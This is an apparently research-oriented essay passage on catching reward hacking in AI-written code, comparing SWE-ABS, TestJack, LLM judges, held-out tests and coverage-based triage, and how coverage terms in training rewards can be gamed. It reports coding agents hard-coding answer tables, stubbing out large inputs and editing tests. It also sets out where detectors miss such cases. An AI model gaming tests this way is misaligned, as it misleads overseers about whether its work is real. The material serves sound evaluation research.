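Coverage added only eight tasks, but the model had already written a broad set of tests with the reference patch in view, and the coverage step could only add what those had missed. The small gain therefore doesn't show what coverage could do by itself. The larger gain from the second stage fits the earlier evidence that tests often run faulty code without exposing the fault.

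The method can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 (10.6%) had new tests that demanded incidental details of the reference patch. One such patch shortened displayed values to 42 characters, and a new test required this limit although the task never mentioned it. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. With the 53 tasks excluded, the system still rejected 1,683 patches. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of correct patches that the uncorrected tests would have rejected. The finding does suggest that someone should check new tests before using them for scoring.

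### Branches that only the submission has

Suppose the reference solution for `count_primes` is a plain loop that tries every divisor up to the square root, with no table. A test at n = 10 runs every line and takes every branch outcome. If SWE-ABS measured coverage on this solution, it would find no gap and add no test in step 4. The table and the faulty fallback exist only in the submission, which SWE-ABS never receives.

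It might still catch the submission indirectly. One of the model's initial tests might use a large n. Or, in the second stage, the model might write a wrong patch that tries only the primes up to 31. That patch passes at n = 1000 and first fails at n = 1370, when it counts 37² = 1369 as prime. A test at 1370 would reject both the patch and the submission, but this depends on the model inventing a fault that happens to fail on the same inputs as the submission.

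Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of their benchmarks, with the same model that TestJack uses, and compared its rejections with those of their full audit. They also tested a part of TestJack that writes tests from the task before looking at any submission:

| Method | Uses submissions to write tests | Submissions rejected | Share of full audit's refutations recovered | Share of rejections the full audit agrees with |
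|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | no | 248 | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| TestJack, task analysis only | no | 345 | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| TestJack, cheaper version | yes, a sample | 1,863 | 72.4% | 49.2% |

TestJack gives two reasons for the poor result of SWE-ABS: it has to guess where submissions will go wrong, and it takes its expectations from the reference patch rather than the description. The first reason seems to matter more, because TestJack's own task analysis (second row) works from the description and recovers only slightly more than SWE-ABS.

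The comparison uses TestJack's full audit as its standard, which favours TestJack. A rejection could be correct even if it doesn't match the audit. Still, the 13.4% and 72.4% figures are for two versions of the same system, and the difference comes from looking at actual submissions.

In the cookie-store task described earlier, 42 submissions passed the official tests, and tests written from the task alone refuted 11 of them. The system then audited three of the other 31, and the four tests from those audits refuted 13 submissions. One of the three audited submissions sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS, although the description allowed only HTTPS, because its condition included an extra entry, `"wss"`. Studying the reference patch would not reveal this entry.

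For an unexecuted fallback, then, the grader should measure coverage on the submission and use the reference solution only to check the expected result.

### How coverage compares with other detectors

A grader can look for special-casing without a coverage tool. Gabor and colleagues compared three methods, none of which used coverage, on 154 hard programming-contest problems where agents could see and edit most of the test cases. They tested the code on up to ten held-out cases per problem, checked whether agents had changed the test files, and had language models judge the final code.

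The judges did best. The researchers tested them on 308 submissions from two agents, Codex and Claude Code, including 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known case. Twelve cases are too few to rank the better judges, and the researchers reviewed by hand mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged, so they could have missed cases that no detector caught.

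Held-out tests added little. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one:

| What the submission turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| reward hacking | 7 |
| a heuristic that works only on some inputs | 3 |
| a correct but slow algorithm | 3 |
| an honest attempt that missed an edge case | 1 |

Three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones. Held-out inputs are chosen without looking at the submission, so they may miss the inputs it fails on.

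Coverage would have missed some of this behaviour too. One Claude Code solution used brute force for n up to 3 and printed 0 for everything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. Any test with a larger n runs this stub fallback, so there may be no coverage gap, even though the problem is obvious to anyone reading the code.

Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where the programs are larger. They also warn that legitimate precomputed answers can look like cheating. Deshpande and colleagues examined 34 coding sessions per judge by hand and found that in most correct detections, the judge quoted specific code, such as a hard-coded pattern or an exception handler that silently let errors pass. The judges also tended to dismiss degenerate implementations as merely poor engineering. A list of unexecuted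 lines might help a judge find the right code to quote, though nobody seems to have tested this.

No published study appears to measure the precision and recall of coverage alone as a detector of broken fallbacks. Precision would be the share of flagged submissions that are broken, and recall the share of broken submissions that are flagged. In the nearest work, *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports the precision and recall of test suites by comparing their verdicts on programs with those of official contest judges, and *hacktrace* (2026) reports the recall of reward-hacking detectors at fixed false-positive rates. *hacktrace* also reports that a narrow signal, a flag for edited tests, scored 0.500, no better than guessing, on tasks where the tests were read-only.

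Most of the data for such a study probably exists already. Someone could measure fallback coverage for the 4,487 submissions in TestJack's audit and compare it with the verdicts. TestJack used coverage to decide where to look, so the comparison would need some verdicts reached without coverage.

### Using gaps to decide what to review

The case for triage is that measuring coverage takes just one more run of tests the grader already has, while a full audit costs roughly $9 per passing submission. That figure is based on the costs Yao and colleagues report for three benchmarks, which come to about $26,000 for 2,931 passing submissions.

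In the earlier made-up example, coverage flagged 330 of 1,000 solutions and caught 45 of the 50 broken fallbacks. Reviewing 330 solutions chosen at random would catch 16 or 17. TestJack's lighter version audits submissions at random, which Yao and colleagues say wastes effort on sound ones. It could pick submissions with an unexecuted fallback more often.

Triage has a drawback if it makes reviewers trust whatever the tool didn't flag. The tool doesn't flag a submission that has no fallback, or one whose tests run the fallback but ignore its result, because neither has a coverage gap. Reviewers should therefore still check a random sample of the unflagged submissions, which would also let them estimate how many broken ones the tool misses.

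### Rejecting submissions automatically

Automatic rejection is attractive for a benchmark with thousands of submissions because it needs no reviewer and treats every submission alike. It would also mean that a task doesn't count as solved until someone has shown that the fallback works.

But the proof is missing mostly because of the tests, which the model usually doesn't choose. In the made-up example, automatic rejection would also throw out about six sound solutions for every broken one.

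Rejecting a submission for failing a test that the gap led to, such as the one at n = 122, is fairer than rejecting it for the gap alone. If nobody can write such a test yet, the benchmark can mark the result as unresolved. A gap that appears in many submissions to one task is also a good reason to add a permanent test to that task.

### Putting coverage into the reward

Coverage is useful in training because the ordinary reward doesn't distinguish code that ran from code that didn't. *StepCoder* (2024) points out that a unit-test result bears only on the code the test executed, so adjusting the model on everything it wrote is ineffective. If `count_primes` passes, an ordinary update makes the whole submission more likely, including five lines that had no effect on the result.

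An obvious remedy is to subtract something for unexecuted code. Let P be 1 if the grading tests pass and 0 otherwise, C the line coverage of the submission's function bodies, and λ the size of the penalty:

reward = P − λ(1 − C).

With λ = 0.5, the versions of `count_primes` would earn:

| Submission | Lines run | Reward | Correct outside the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| table, then the faulty fallback | 2 of 7 | 0.64 | up to n = 121 |
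| table, then a correct fallback | 2 of 7 | 0.64 | always |
| table, then `return 0` | 2 of 3 | 0.83 | only up to n = 2 |
| table only, `return KNOWN[n]` | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | never |
| `KNOWN.get` with the faulty `slow` | all | 1.00 | up to n = 121 |
| a correct general algorithm, no table | all | 1.00 | always |

The penalty encourages a model to drop the table if it can write the general algorithm, but if it can't, the easiest way to raise the reward is to delete the fallback. The sound fast path in the second row also gets a lower reward than a function that crashes on every new input.

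Training can push a model towards programs like that. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes a system that trains a model partly on test results, with a term that keeps the model close to its starting version. Without this term, the model repeatedly produced very short programs that exploited odd cases in automatically generated tests. The reward did not include a coverage penalty, and adding one would have further encouraged short programs.

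A milder option is to leave unexecuted lines out of the update, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages them. This removes the incentive to delete the fallback, but it doesn't reward the model for making the fallback correct.

A more direct approach is to run every submission on fresh inputs and compare its outputs with the reference solution's. With a new random n up to 5,000 in each round, `return KNOWN[n]`, the stub and the faulty fallback would almost always fail, while both correct versions would pass. Every submission needs these tests because, if only those with a coverage gap got them, a model could avoid them by deleting the fallback.

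### Rewarding coverage in a model that writes tests

The incentive is different when the model writes tests for a fixed program that someone else wrote, because the model can't raise its coverage by deleting code.

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters this way. During training, it wrote unit tests for programs known to be correct. In the basic version, the reward was −2 for a test that crashed and −1.5 for one that expected the wrong result. Coverage counted only if the test passed, and the reward was then its branch coverage, between 0 and 1.

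With this reward, the model preferred tests of ordinary inputs and neglected boundary cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the small extra reward for the last few branches. They replaced the coverage c with

r(c) = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

where a larger α makes the curve steeper near full coverage. With α = 3, for instance, raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10. In the ablation, this change raised average branch coverage from 92.1% to 97.4% on a benchmark called MBPP+, and the share of passing tests rose from 80.0% to 83.7%.

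The purpose of these tests is to choose among several candidate programs by picking the one that passes the most. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidates for MBPP+, random choice gave a correct program 71.3% of the time and the trained model's tests gave one 76.9% of the time. Shi and colleagues also derive how accurate the tests need to be for such a vote:

p ≥ (1 + √((2/M) ln(N(1 − q)/(1 − q′)))) / (1 + c).

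Here p is the probability that a test's expected result is right, M the number of test suites, N the number of candidates, q the probability that any one candidate is correct, q′ the desired probability of picking a correct one, and c the average branch coverage. As M grows, the minimum p approaches 1/(1 + c). Higher coverage can make up for some wrong expected results, but even with full coverage, slightly more than half must be right. With 50% coverage, about two thirds must be right.

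This reward also has a loophole, because its formula gives nothing for assertions. A test that ran every branch and checked nothing would pass and collect the full coverage reward. The trained model wrote few assertions, 2.4 per test class on another benchmark, HumanEval+, compared with 5.4 for GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues see this as avoiding redundancy, and the tests do check something useful, since they led to a better choice of programs. A reward could guard against the loophole by also requiring tests to fail when someone reverses a branch, as Veritas does.

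The correctness of the training programs also matters. If the model had trained on the faulty `count_primes`, it would have earned a reward for a test expecting 31 at n = 122 and lost 1.5 points for one expecting 30. A grader who uses such a model on submissions should let it choose inputs that reach the fallback, but should take the expected results from the reference solution.
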